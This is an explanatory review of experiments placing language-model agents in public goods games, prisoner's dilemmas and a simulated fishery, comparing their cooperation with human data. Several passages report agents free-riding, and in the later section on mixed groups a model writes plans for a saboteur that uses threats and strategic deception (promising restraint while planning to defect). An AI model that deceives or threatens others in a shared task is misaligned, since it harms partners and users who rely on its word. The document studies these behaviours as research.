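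In the plain one-shot games, all the newer models defected, in most cases every time, whether or not they reasoned. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, but it free-rode in about 80% of public goods games. The 2025 studies had found a gap between reasoning and conventional models, but that gap had closed because the conventional models had become free-riders too. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that companies now train all their models on reasoning text that earlier models produced.

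The prompt is another possible explanation. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, whereas Li and Shirado's prompt left the preferable strategy uncertain. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's games but in only about 20% of those in *CoopEval*. Most of the agents in *CoopEval* also had to write out their reasoning, which had reduced GPT-4o's contributions before. Newer models can evidently play selfishly when a user asks them to, but the evidence is mixed on whether they would do so unprompted. Teo's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a 48-fold difference in how often 25 models cooperated across 38 games.

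Reasoning can help when restraint serves the agent's own interest, as van Erven and colleagues found in GovSim. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, groups of agents write their own laws for a scarce fishery. The whole group survived in 27.5% of runs with extended reasoning, compared with 2.5% without it.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that cooperating could serve a selfish agent. They compared four arrangements:

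- In repeated play, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players meet new partners each round and see their partners' past actions. A fuller version also shows how those partners' earlier partners behaved.
- With a mediator, players can hand their decision to a third party that follows a published rule.
- With a contract, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

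For the last two, each agent proposes a mediator or contract, and the group votes before playing.

The contract removes the second-order problem. In the three-player game, everyone gets 1.5 points if all contribute, and a lone free-rider gets 2 while the others get 1. If a contract makes every free-rider pay 0.6 points, divided among those who contribute, the lone free-rider ends with 1.4, less than the 1.5 it would have got by contributing. Nobody has to spend points on punishment, because the program enforces the contract. No points are lost either, because the payment goes to other players.

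A mediator can achieve the same by contributing for all three players if they all delegate to it, and contributing for none of them otherwise. A player that stays out then has no contributions to exploit.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, the fuller reputation system, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation among selfish players, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the first two cases. The proof does not rule out bad outcomes, since universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The experiment shows how often actual models find the good one. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games:

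| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' actions only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps, as they might if users switched to whichever model served them best. This drives out the last cooperators in the plain game and, under the other rules, the models that cannot use those rules. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed to delegate to the mediator even when the group had chosen a good one.

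The high score for contracts depends on free, perfect enforcement and a currency that players can transfer, and neither is guaranteed outside a game. But the agents did manage the hard part of drafting, since 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game made contributing at least as good as free-riding for each player, whatever the others did.

Reputation did worst, but weak incentives don't explain why. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Cooperation also rose when further rounds became less likely, although it should have fallen. Both results suggest that the models could not use the records properly and that they punished bad records more readily than they rewarded good ones.

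Hugo Dante's *From Swords to Syntax* (2025) concerns agents in a commons with and without sanction mechanisms. In the fishery of *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a majority can vote to return an overfisher's catch to the lake. This penalty repairs some of the damage, as a contract payment does, whereas a fine that destroys tokens does not.

### Choosing partners by reputation

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, got much better results from reputation. They used 20 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, some described as prosocial and others as self-interested. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and of its own standing, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also share gossip, and it decided whether to keep the partner for future rounds.

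The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the proceeds, and a public goods game about joining a voluntary energy-saving programme. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
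| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own assessments. About 90% of it was positive, so it was a poor way to warn others about free-riders.

Partner choice probably explains much of the difference from *CoopEval*, where the program matched players at random. An agent that can drop a bad partner can punish it at almost no loss to itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agents formed clusters that isolated defectors. Ren and colleagues also gave some agents prosocial descriptions, while Tewolde and colleagues told all of theirs to pursue their own points.

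Exclusion cannot fully explain the energy-saving result, because lower demand benefits everyone, including agents that nobody wants to talk to. Writing about their own reputations may also have led agents to save energy. An agent that must regularly describe how others see it has a reminder to behave well in every prompt, even if no one would ever act on its reputation. Ren and colleagues always removed self-assessments and assessments of others together, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of a working reputation system from that of a repeated reminder.

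## Model contributions compared with human data

People who play the public goods game contribute about half of their tokens in the first round. Contributions then fall from round to round, towards zero without reaching it. Human play is a demanding benchmark for language models because a player that is purely selfish or steadily generous would not reproduce this pattern.

The closest comparison uses human data from St. Gallen, Switzerland, one of the places where Herrmann and colleagues ran their game. There, 96 people played in groups of four for ten rounds. When they could not punish one another, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. At that rate, group members who each contributed 10 tokens in the first round would contribute about 2 each in the last.

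### Why human contributions fall

*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) asked participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and about a third were free-riders. According to Teo, a conditional cooperator typically adds 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each one-token increase in the others' average contribution.

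One free-rider can start a decline in contributions among conditional cooperators. Suppose three players each give what the other members gave on average in the previous round, while a fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they drop to 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth, even though none of them set out to free-ride.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, traced the decline in contributions mainly to imperfect matching. Many people give more when others do, but prefer to give slightly less than the others. If all four players gave 90% of what the others had just given, contributions would fall from 10 tokens to 3.9 by the tenth round, even with no free-riders in the group. A falling average therefore doesn't show that people have worked out the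 selfish equilibrium.

### One model family at six sizes

In a single-author working draft from June 2026, Teo gave the St. Gallen game to Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. The draft covers six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varies four other settings:

- five temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.3;
- two levels of quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory;
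- base models, which only continue a text, and versions with further training to follow instructions;
- neutral, cooperative and competitive descriptions of the game.

That makes 360 combinations. In each one, 24 groups of four played ten rounds, as in St. Gallen. Agents saw their own past contributions and the others' anonymous contributions, and were prompted to reply with only a number.

The table shows the average change per round for each size. It also shows the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the models' choices and the humans', which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

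| Players | Change per round (tokens) | Distance from human choices |
|---|---|---|
| People in St. Gallen | −0.91 | 0 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | +0.243 | 0.412 |
| 1.5 billion | +0.129 | 0.486 |
| 3 billion | +0.191 | 0.449 |
| 7 billion | +0.126 | 0.515 |
| 14 billion | +0.160 | 0.425 |
| 32 billion | +0.145 | 0.396 |

Average contributions rose at every size. They declined in a few combinations, all of them 3-billion-parameter models with the competitive description, but by at most 0.63 tokens a round.

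Instruction training had the largest effect on the first contribution, which was higher in the instruction-trained models. Quantisation made no measurable difference between models of the same size. A higher temperature spread the choices more widely, but only around a single typical value, whereas the spread in St. Gallen came from different people playing in different ways.

### Matching in a hypothetical and in play

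Teo also asked three of the models the 2001 question of what they would contribute if the other three players each gave a stated amount. The prompt used eleven amounts from 0 to 20 tokens, with twenty answers for each. For every extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, depending on temperature, and the 7-billion model added 0.25 to 0.34. The 32-billion model added 0.47 to 0.70, about as much as human conditional cooperators do.

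Yet contributions by models of that size drifted upwards in the actual game. In the draft, Teo concludes that the models can respond sensibly to others' contributions but do not revise their response as the game goes on, and calls them static players that retrieve a habitual answer for a type of game.

Group averages are weaker evidence than they seem about whether agents adjust to one another's contributions. Four players who match one another perfectly and all start at 10 tokens will stay at 10, even though each is responding to the others in every round. Groups made up of copies of one model often lack the free-rider, or the player who gives slightly less than the others, who sets off the decline among people. Placing one agent with scripted partners whose contributions fall would test its adjustment more directly.

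Two other tests support the claim better. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-trained model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a game that continued with 80% probability after each round than when it described a ten-round game. But in a round that the prompt identified as the last, the model gave its usual amount at all but one temperature. People typically give somewhat less in the last round, and a selfish player would give nothing.

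### Punishment without a gain

Punishment transformed the human game. With it, final-round contributions rose from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. Teo gave the models the same option, at a cost of 1 token for every 3 taken from the target. These are the final-round contributions of the instruction-trained models with the neutral description:

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
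| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 |

At every size, the models contributed slightly less when punishment was available. Without punishment, they were giving far more than people did by the final round, so there was less free-riding to correct.

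In the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The 32-billion model mostly punished low contributors, as deterring free-riding would require, and the 3-billion model showed no clear pattern. Human players sometimes punish high contributors in revenge for earlier punishment, but revenge does not seem to explain the models' choices, because the correlation between the punishment an agent received and the punishment it gave in the next round was close to zero at every size.

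Teo tried calling the sanction a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. No word consistently raised or lowered contributions, though the 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution ranged from 5.92 tokens with "points" to 10.70 with "punishment".

The design may explain part of this failure. None of the published prompts for the contribution decision mentions that punishment will follow, so agents may have had to infer the threat from lower earnings in earlier rounds. The program also counted any unreadable reply as a decision not to punish. Teo treats the direction of the punishment as a secondary finding that needs replication, because it changed with model size and wording.

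### A shared target under changing risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested newer models in a game about avoiding a collective loss. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

If players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of loss. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so a group maximizes its average payoff by contributing nothing below that risk and meeting the target above it. In the original human experiment with these rules, half of the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%.

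The researchers ran ten self-play games per model at each of eleven risk levels, from 0% to 100%. The last column of the table shows how much of the best attainable average payoff the groups lost.

| Model | Units given per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
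| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok contributed about 20 units per player at every positive risk, whether it was 10% or 90%. Grok's agents gave far more than the group needed. Contributing the same amount at every positive risk is not necessarily a mistake, because a very cautious player might give 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything. Four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent.

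Qwen3-235B's agents usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, so their groups almost always fell just short of the target. People's contributions also decline towards the end, but in this game a group that has already contributed most of the target amount gains nothing by stopping one round early.

Two phrases in the prompt hinted at an equal split, but no model contributed less when the researchers removed them. Telling agents that only their own final cash mattered had a much larger effect. At zero risk, Claude Haiku's average contribution fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4, while Grok's hardly changed. The standard prompt never stated a goal, whereas human participants play for real money. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the prompt. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution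 at 10% risk (7.7 units) to an equal share at 90% (20.1).

When asked separately, three of the models could usually say which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but in the game they contributed the same amount whatever the risk. Teo found a similar gap between hypothetical answers and play.

The models responded to their partners, so "static" is too strong a description of these newer models. In games with scripted players, the partners' behaviour accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while risk accounted for at most 5%, including its interaction with partner type. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units in total when the other five players always gave the maximum, since they would reach the target without it. But the models rarely made the contributions that would have earned them the most. They made an optimal series of choices in only 186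 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the optimum was the equal share that they tended to contribute anyway.

Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups did. The Qwen3-235B agent's missing contribution in the last round was often enough to make the group fail. Within any one game the lowest contributor earns the most, and in a simulated population of six agents that copied higher earners, Qwen3-235B did best. But in a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk.

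### Game names, visibility and wealth

Some experiments reproduce the direction of a human effect but not its size. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran public goods games with GPT-4o-mini agents that had memories, made plans and walked to a separate room to contribute. The agents played in groups of three or four with a multiplier of 1.6, and most games had only one round.

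In an earlier human experiment, people who heard the name "Teamwork Game" contributed 60% of their money, while those who heard "Taxation Game" contributed 40%. The name had a larger effect on the agents, which gave more than 60% in the "Teamwork Game" and less than 40% in the "Taxation Game".

The agents' response to visible contributions was even more exaggerated compared with people's. In a review of laboratory studies, making contributions visible raised human contributions by 6% on average, but it raised the agents' contributions from about 35% of their money to about 60%. The agents' figures come from only five games with visible contributions and five without.

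In a third test, players started with $20, $50 or $80. Among people, the richest players contribute less in groups with poorer players than in groups where everyone is equally rich. Agents with $80 did the same, giving 63% of their money in equal groups and 44% in unequal ones. The changes for agents with $20 or $50 were too small to distinguish from chance.

A model could produce such results by recalling the published experiments. To make this less likely, Sreedhar and colleagues borrowed phrases about unity and profit from a study of a different game. Agents contributed about 65% after reading phrases such as "we are family", compared with 30% after reading phrases about making a deal. The agents were therefore not just repeating the result of one public goods paper, though they could still have drawn on general knowledge of how psychology experiments turn out.

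In five-round games, the Teamwork agents' contributions fell from 75% to 55% of their initial money, while the Taxation agents' rose from 30% to 45%. Sreedhar and colleagues interpret this as the name's effect fading. But each group contained two agents of each type, so the agents may have moved towards what their partners were giving. The average over both types fell from 52.5% to 50%, much less than contributions decline in human groups. Agents also carried their winnings forward, so a constant contribution in dollars would be a shrinking share of what they held.

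### A study that did find a decline

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, an agent either put 10 units into a shared pool or kept them. The pool was multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split equally, so an agent got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of the 10 units it contributed. An agent always ended up with more by keeping its units, but only 0.3 units more at the highest multiplier.

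All three models cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and fell over the rounds, faster in Vietnamese than in English. By the end, the agents in a group mostly made the same choice, usually to keep their units.

This decline looks much more human than Teo's rising averages, but differences in the prompts could have produced it without any human-like process. Huynh and colleagues told agents to maximise their own payoff and gave them cooperative or selfish personalities. Agents with selfish personalities contributed between 0% and about 2% of the time. Agents also had to contribute everything or nothing, so they could not match their partners by giving slightly less. Claude's averages come from eight runs and GPT-4o's from six, and the researchers had no human data from the same game for comparison.

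### Twenty-five models against the human average

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers the widest range of models. Cooperation rates run from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Human averages fall in between, at about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and 37.7% of the endowment in public goods games.

Those human figures are only a rough reference point. The model rates pool ten games, including three public goods games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, which gives players reasons to cooperate that a one-shot game lacks. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing and game. Nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial each, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano did not face the same opponents.

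Affonso also measured how each model responded to its opponent's last move, which makes the comparison less dependent on who the opponent was:

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three are conditional cooperators in a broad sense. Llama 3.3 70B instead cooperated slightly more with opponents that had just defected, and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated.

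Models that otherwise look alike differ in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, which is consistent with defecting more once nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. An average over ten rounds would hide this difference. Neither model resembles people, whose cooperation typically drops to between 10% and 20% by the last round.

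### The same average from different players

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared models with people at several levels of detail. They recreated a human experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in one of two networks, a regular grid of 625 players or a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the program reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round. The prompts called the two choices green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

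Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. A version of Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the team used it for the detailed comparison. Its group-level match with the human data is therefore partly a result of how it was chosen, at least on the grid. As with the human participants, cooperation among its agents fell over the early rounds and then stabilized.

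The individual players differed much more. This table gives the average cooperation rate and, after the ± sign, its standard deviation across players:

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% ± 17.0 | 29.1% ± 6.9 |
| Irregular network | 40.5% ± 15.8 | 31.4% ± 14.8 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% ± 20.9 | 23.8% ± 4.7 |
| Irregular network, reshuffled | 32.2% ± 20.9 | 36.1% ± 8.9 |

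Some people cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever, but most agents cooperated at close to the average rate for agents. The exception was the irregular network, where agents had different numbers of neighbours and their cooperation rates varied nearly as much as people's. Even there, hypothetical players who each cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the human average, matched the human distribution better than the Llama agents did.

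The agents also followed different rules from people. After an agent on the grid cooperated, its probability of cooperating again typically differed by about 40 percentage points from that of a person with the same share of cooperating neighbours. After a defection, cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect on agents from the one they had on people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some of the results closer to the human data but did not remove this mismatch.

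### Models as substitute subjects

Researchers would like to use language models in place of human participants, because models are cheaper and can play thousands of games. For this to work, how the models respond to other players matters more than whether their average contribution is right. For example, four players who always give 10 tokens have the same average in every round as four who start at 10 and then match the others' average from the previous round. These averages can't be used to predict how each group would react if a free-rider replaced one member. The remaining players in the first group would keep giving 10, while those in the second would fall to 3.0 within three rounds.

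Punishment slightly reduced contributions among Qwen 2.5 agents but raised the human groups' final contributions about fivefold, so someone who tested a system of fines on these agents would be misled about its effect. Sreedhar and colleagues argue that simulations could still help policymakers anticipate the direction of an effect. Their own three comparisons support this, but the punishment results show that the direction can also be wrong.

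By pooling different model settings, Teo raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. Pooling gives a more realistic range of choices, but it doesn't make any individual agent revise its behaviour as people do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues recommend checking simulated players against human averages, individual differences and responses to context before using them to study an intervention.

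Validation against human data applies only to the model version tested, so a researcher who upgrades would have to repeat it. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

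## Greedy newcomers and mixed groups

In most GovSim experiments, all five agents run on the same model with the same instructions. A member with different aims, or worse arithmetic, could undo the others' restraint. Piatti and colleagues tested this by adding a selfish agent to a group after its members had time to agree on a sustainable catch.

### A newcomer who only wants money

Four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months, and a fifth joins in the fourth. The newcomer has not seen the earlier harvests or conversations. In the fishery, its prompt says that it wants to expand its business, is willing to break rules and does not care whether the lake has any fish in the future. Piatti and colleagues also changed the other agents' prompt to describe them as locals who care about their village. Any difference from the standard game therefore reflects both the newcomer and the changed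 prompt.

This table compares the standard game with the newcomer version, with five runs per setting:

| Version | Runs lasting twelve months | Mean survival time (months) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 → 5 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 98% → 86% |
| Pasture | 1 → 0 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 95% → 87% |
| Pollution | 2 → 0 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 91% → 43% |
| All | 8 → 5 | 9.3 → 6.6 | 94.4% → 71.7% |

The overall survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs in 15. Even if the newcomer had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear nearly half the time.

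The average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8 units per agent, but these figures do not seem to cover the same period. In the pasture and pollution versions, the newcomer groups gained about 12 units per agent, although five agents cannot exhaust a stock of 100 without taking at least 19 each. The newcomer figures presumably leave out the three months before the newcomer arrived. In the fishery, agents in the newcomer groups caught 81 tons each, more than the 71 tons GPT-4o's agents caught in the standard game. The paper's table shows a fall from 108.8 tons, but that baseline is the result for GPT-4-turbo.

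The drop in equality is the clearest result, at least in the fishery and the pollution version. If the four locals in the fishery caught equal amounts, an equality score of 86% means the newcomer caught about 139 tons, roughly twice the 67 or so that each local caught. The lake still survived in every run.

In the pollution version, the published averages and standard deviations exactly match three groups collapsing in the fourth month and two collapsing before the newcomer arrived. If so, the newcomer can explain at most three of the five failures. In those three, an equality score of 43% implies that the newcomer used about 77 of the river's 100 units in its first month. The other agents had no chance to object, because the group talks only after the harvest.

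### How a group talked the newcomer down

In one fishery run that Piatti and colleagues plot, the newcomer takes a large catch in the fourth month and smaller ones afterwards. A conversation they publish and attribute to GPT-4 shows how such a change can begin. Luke, the newcomer, has taken 40 of the group's 80 tons. John points this out and asks Luke to consider a different strategy. Luke admits he was "more aggressive" and suggests a meeting to work out a sustainable plan for everyone.

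The conversation took place while the lake could still recover. The 20 tons left would double to 40, and the group could refill the lake by not fishing for two months. If Luke had asked for 60 tons instead of 40, the lake would have been empty.

Luke's instructions also made persuasion easier. The prompt added text about not caring for the lake's future but kept the standard rules, which tell every fisherman to optimise long-term income. John's argument appealed to that income goal. A newcomer that wants money has a reason to listen, because it will earn more if there are fish to catch next month.

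### One weak model among strong ones

A member can also overfish without any instruction to be greedy. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, which sustains the fishery on its own, with GPT-4o-mini, which empties the lake in the first month when all five agents run on it. They also tried one GPT-4o-mini agent with four GPT-4-turbo agents. Each combination had three runs:

| Group | Runs lasting twelve months | Mean survival time (months) |
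|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 3.7 |

The stronger model did get the weaker one to fish more sustainably when the fish stock had not already collapsed. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent explains that it caught 20 tons to get ahead. After a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposes a limit of 10 tons each, it agrees on the condition that everyone else does the same. With only one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, the DeepSeek-V3 agents could also fish less for a while to make up for its first catch. The fish stock survived, but the average catch was 96 tons per agent, compared with 119 in all-DeepSeek-V3 groups.

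Groups with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents failed because their first harvest, taken before the agents could talk, did too much damage for conversation to help. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a strong minority can persuade a weak majority.

The failure with GPT-4-turbo is more surprising, because that model catches the maximum of 120 tons per agent when it plays with its own copies. Keeping to the usual quota after the lake had shrunk may have caused the collapse. Suppose four agents take 10 tons in the first month and the fifth takes 20. The lake then starts the second month with 80 tons. If everyone keeps to 10 tons from then on, it falls to 60 tons in the third month and 20 in the fourth, when the agents empty it. This is close to the observed average of 3.7 months. Catching only 6 tons each in the second month would have refilled the lake, so the group needed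 to agree on a temporary cut as well as the normal limit.

Curvo and colleagues suggest that developers could save computing power by mixing large and small models. But the only combination that survived in every run had just one small model in five, and survival also depended on which large model was in the majority.

### Two defectors in a public goods game

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) mixed six model families in a 20-round public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 1.6. When each model played only with copies of itself, with no communication or manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always contributed something. DeepSeek V3 contributed 64% of the time, Grok 3 contributed 16% of the time, and Qwen Plus never contributed.

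The researchers then formed groups from five of the six families. With an elected manager who could punish and reward, agents in every mix contributed in 99% to 100% of their turns. Without the manager, the contribution rate hardly changed in the mix that left out Qwen, but it fell by between 9 and 19.5 percentage points in the other five. In every mix with both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. Four Claude agents, however, kept one Qwen agent contributing, and that group's cooperation rate was 99.5%.

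Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector in five but not two. Their results only partly support this, because the mix without Grok also lost at least 9 points, even though Qwen was its only habitual defector. The outcome therefore seems to depend on which models make up the majority as well as on the number of defectors. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a contribution of even one token as cooperation.

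### Six ways to ruin a fishery

The newcomer in Piatti and colleagues' test had a short description of its character and could change its mind. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, gave the bad member a detailed plan. They used GovSim with four agents, one of which followed one of six kinds of uncooperative behaviour. The table lists them roughly from the fastest collapse to the slowest:

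| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Acts early to leave the others with worse options |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share |
| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens to take everything if anyone objects |
| Panic buying | Overharvests because it fears that others will do so first |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint while planning to defect |
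| Punishment | Harvests heavily after someone breaks a limit |

Before each game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans, with a harvest and a message for each of the twelve months. It rejected plans that did not fit the behaviour or the rules, then chose the one that scored best for payoff, persuasiveness, difficulty of detection and faithfulness to the behaviour. After each month, it revised the rest of the plan in response to what had happened.

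These are the mean survival times, with survival rates in brackets. The last column averages over the six behaviours:

| Model | No bad member | One bad member |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 (100%) | 6.0 (20%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 (100%) | 5.2 (0%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 (80%) | 3.5 (0%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 (20%) | 2.0 (0%) |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 (33%) | 4.6 (20%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 (0%) | 1.0 (0%) |

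According to the paper's abstract, cooperative groups always survive, and any uncooperative behaviour can cause a collapse within one to seven rounds. The first claim is true only of the two GPT models. Collapse is possible but not certain, since a fifth of the GPT-5-mini groups with a bad member lasted the full year. A bad member still has a large effect on the GPT groups, much worse than the newcomer's effect in Piatti and colleagues' fishery, where every group survived.

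Planning explains part of the difference. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, a single plan without screening or revision reduced a combined score for the health of the fishery to 51% of its normal level, compared with 16% for the full procedure. The prompt for greedy exploitation also includes an instruction not to compromise or reduce the harvest for others, so discussion was very unlikely to change the agent's behaviour.

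That prompt produces an ineffective kind of selfishness. It sets a target of at least 200 units over the game, and the best-scoring plan takes 25 units a month until the lake is empty, for an expected total of 145. If the other three agents take 10 tons each, as GPT-4.1-mini's agents normally do, a free-rider could take 20 tons a month, or 240 a year, without shrinking a full lake. The experiment shows how much damage a determined saboteur can do, but a competent free-rider would have reason to preserve the fishery.

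Punishment lasted longest because the agent held back until someone else broke its limit. In a sample plan, it harvests 6 to 8 tons and warns that it will take 40 tons every month if anyone exceeds 8. A threat like this could support cooperation, but with a limit of 8 the agent would punish neighbours for a harmless catch of 10, since a full lake can sustain 12.5 tons for each of four agents.

### Members who always contribute

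The opposite intervention is to add unconditional contributors, members that give everything. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, put zero, one or two of them in public goods groups of ten. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its current wealth to contribute in each of ten rounds. The program tripled the contributions and divided them equally among the ten, so an agent got back 0.3 of each token it gave.

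The team ran 108 games and analysed only the ordinary agents. In games without unconditional contributors, these agents typically began by giving about 55% of their wealth, and their giving then fell by an estimated 3.1 percentage points a round in the statistical model's reference condition. Adding one unconditional contributor almost stopped the decline, and adding two turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points a round.

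Hu and colleagues argue that the other agents had not adopted a norm of contributing. Their main evidence comes from an eleventh round, in which each agent played once with nine strangers, none of whom was an unconditional contributor. Agents whose earlier groups had included one or two unconditional contributors gave no more than agents whose groups had included none. Contributions depended much more on the model. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave generously, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of 10 tokens and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 gave more only if it had previously played with two unconditional contributors while everyone's contributions were public.

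This test is hard for a language model to pass because the agents kept only a summary of their beliefs from the earlier rounds. Playing the game did not change the models themselves, so anything missing from the summary could not affect the final choice. Still, the generous members' influence did not carry over to a new group, which matters to anyone hoping to use them as a lasting fix.

The second piece of evidence is weaker. Before contributing, each agent predicted what share the others would give. With two unconditional contributors in the group, agents' predictions fell 5.0 points further below the others' true average, and their contributions fell 4.1 points further below their predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret the 4.1-point change as increased free-riding. But if all eight ordinary agents give 60% and the two unconditional contributors give 100%, the others' average is 69% for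 each ordinary agent. Each ordinary agent is then 9 points below that average, which is about the sum of the two changes, even though it gives as much as the other ordinary agents.

In the agents' written reasoning, words about cooperation were equally common whether there were zero or two unconditional contributors, which fits the claim that no norm had taken hold. Words about risk fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters, but that change is too small to show much about why the agents gave more.

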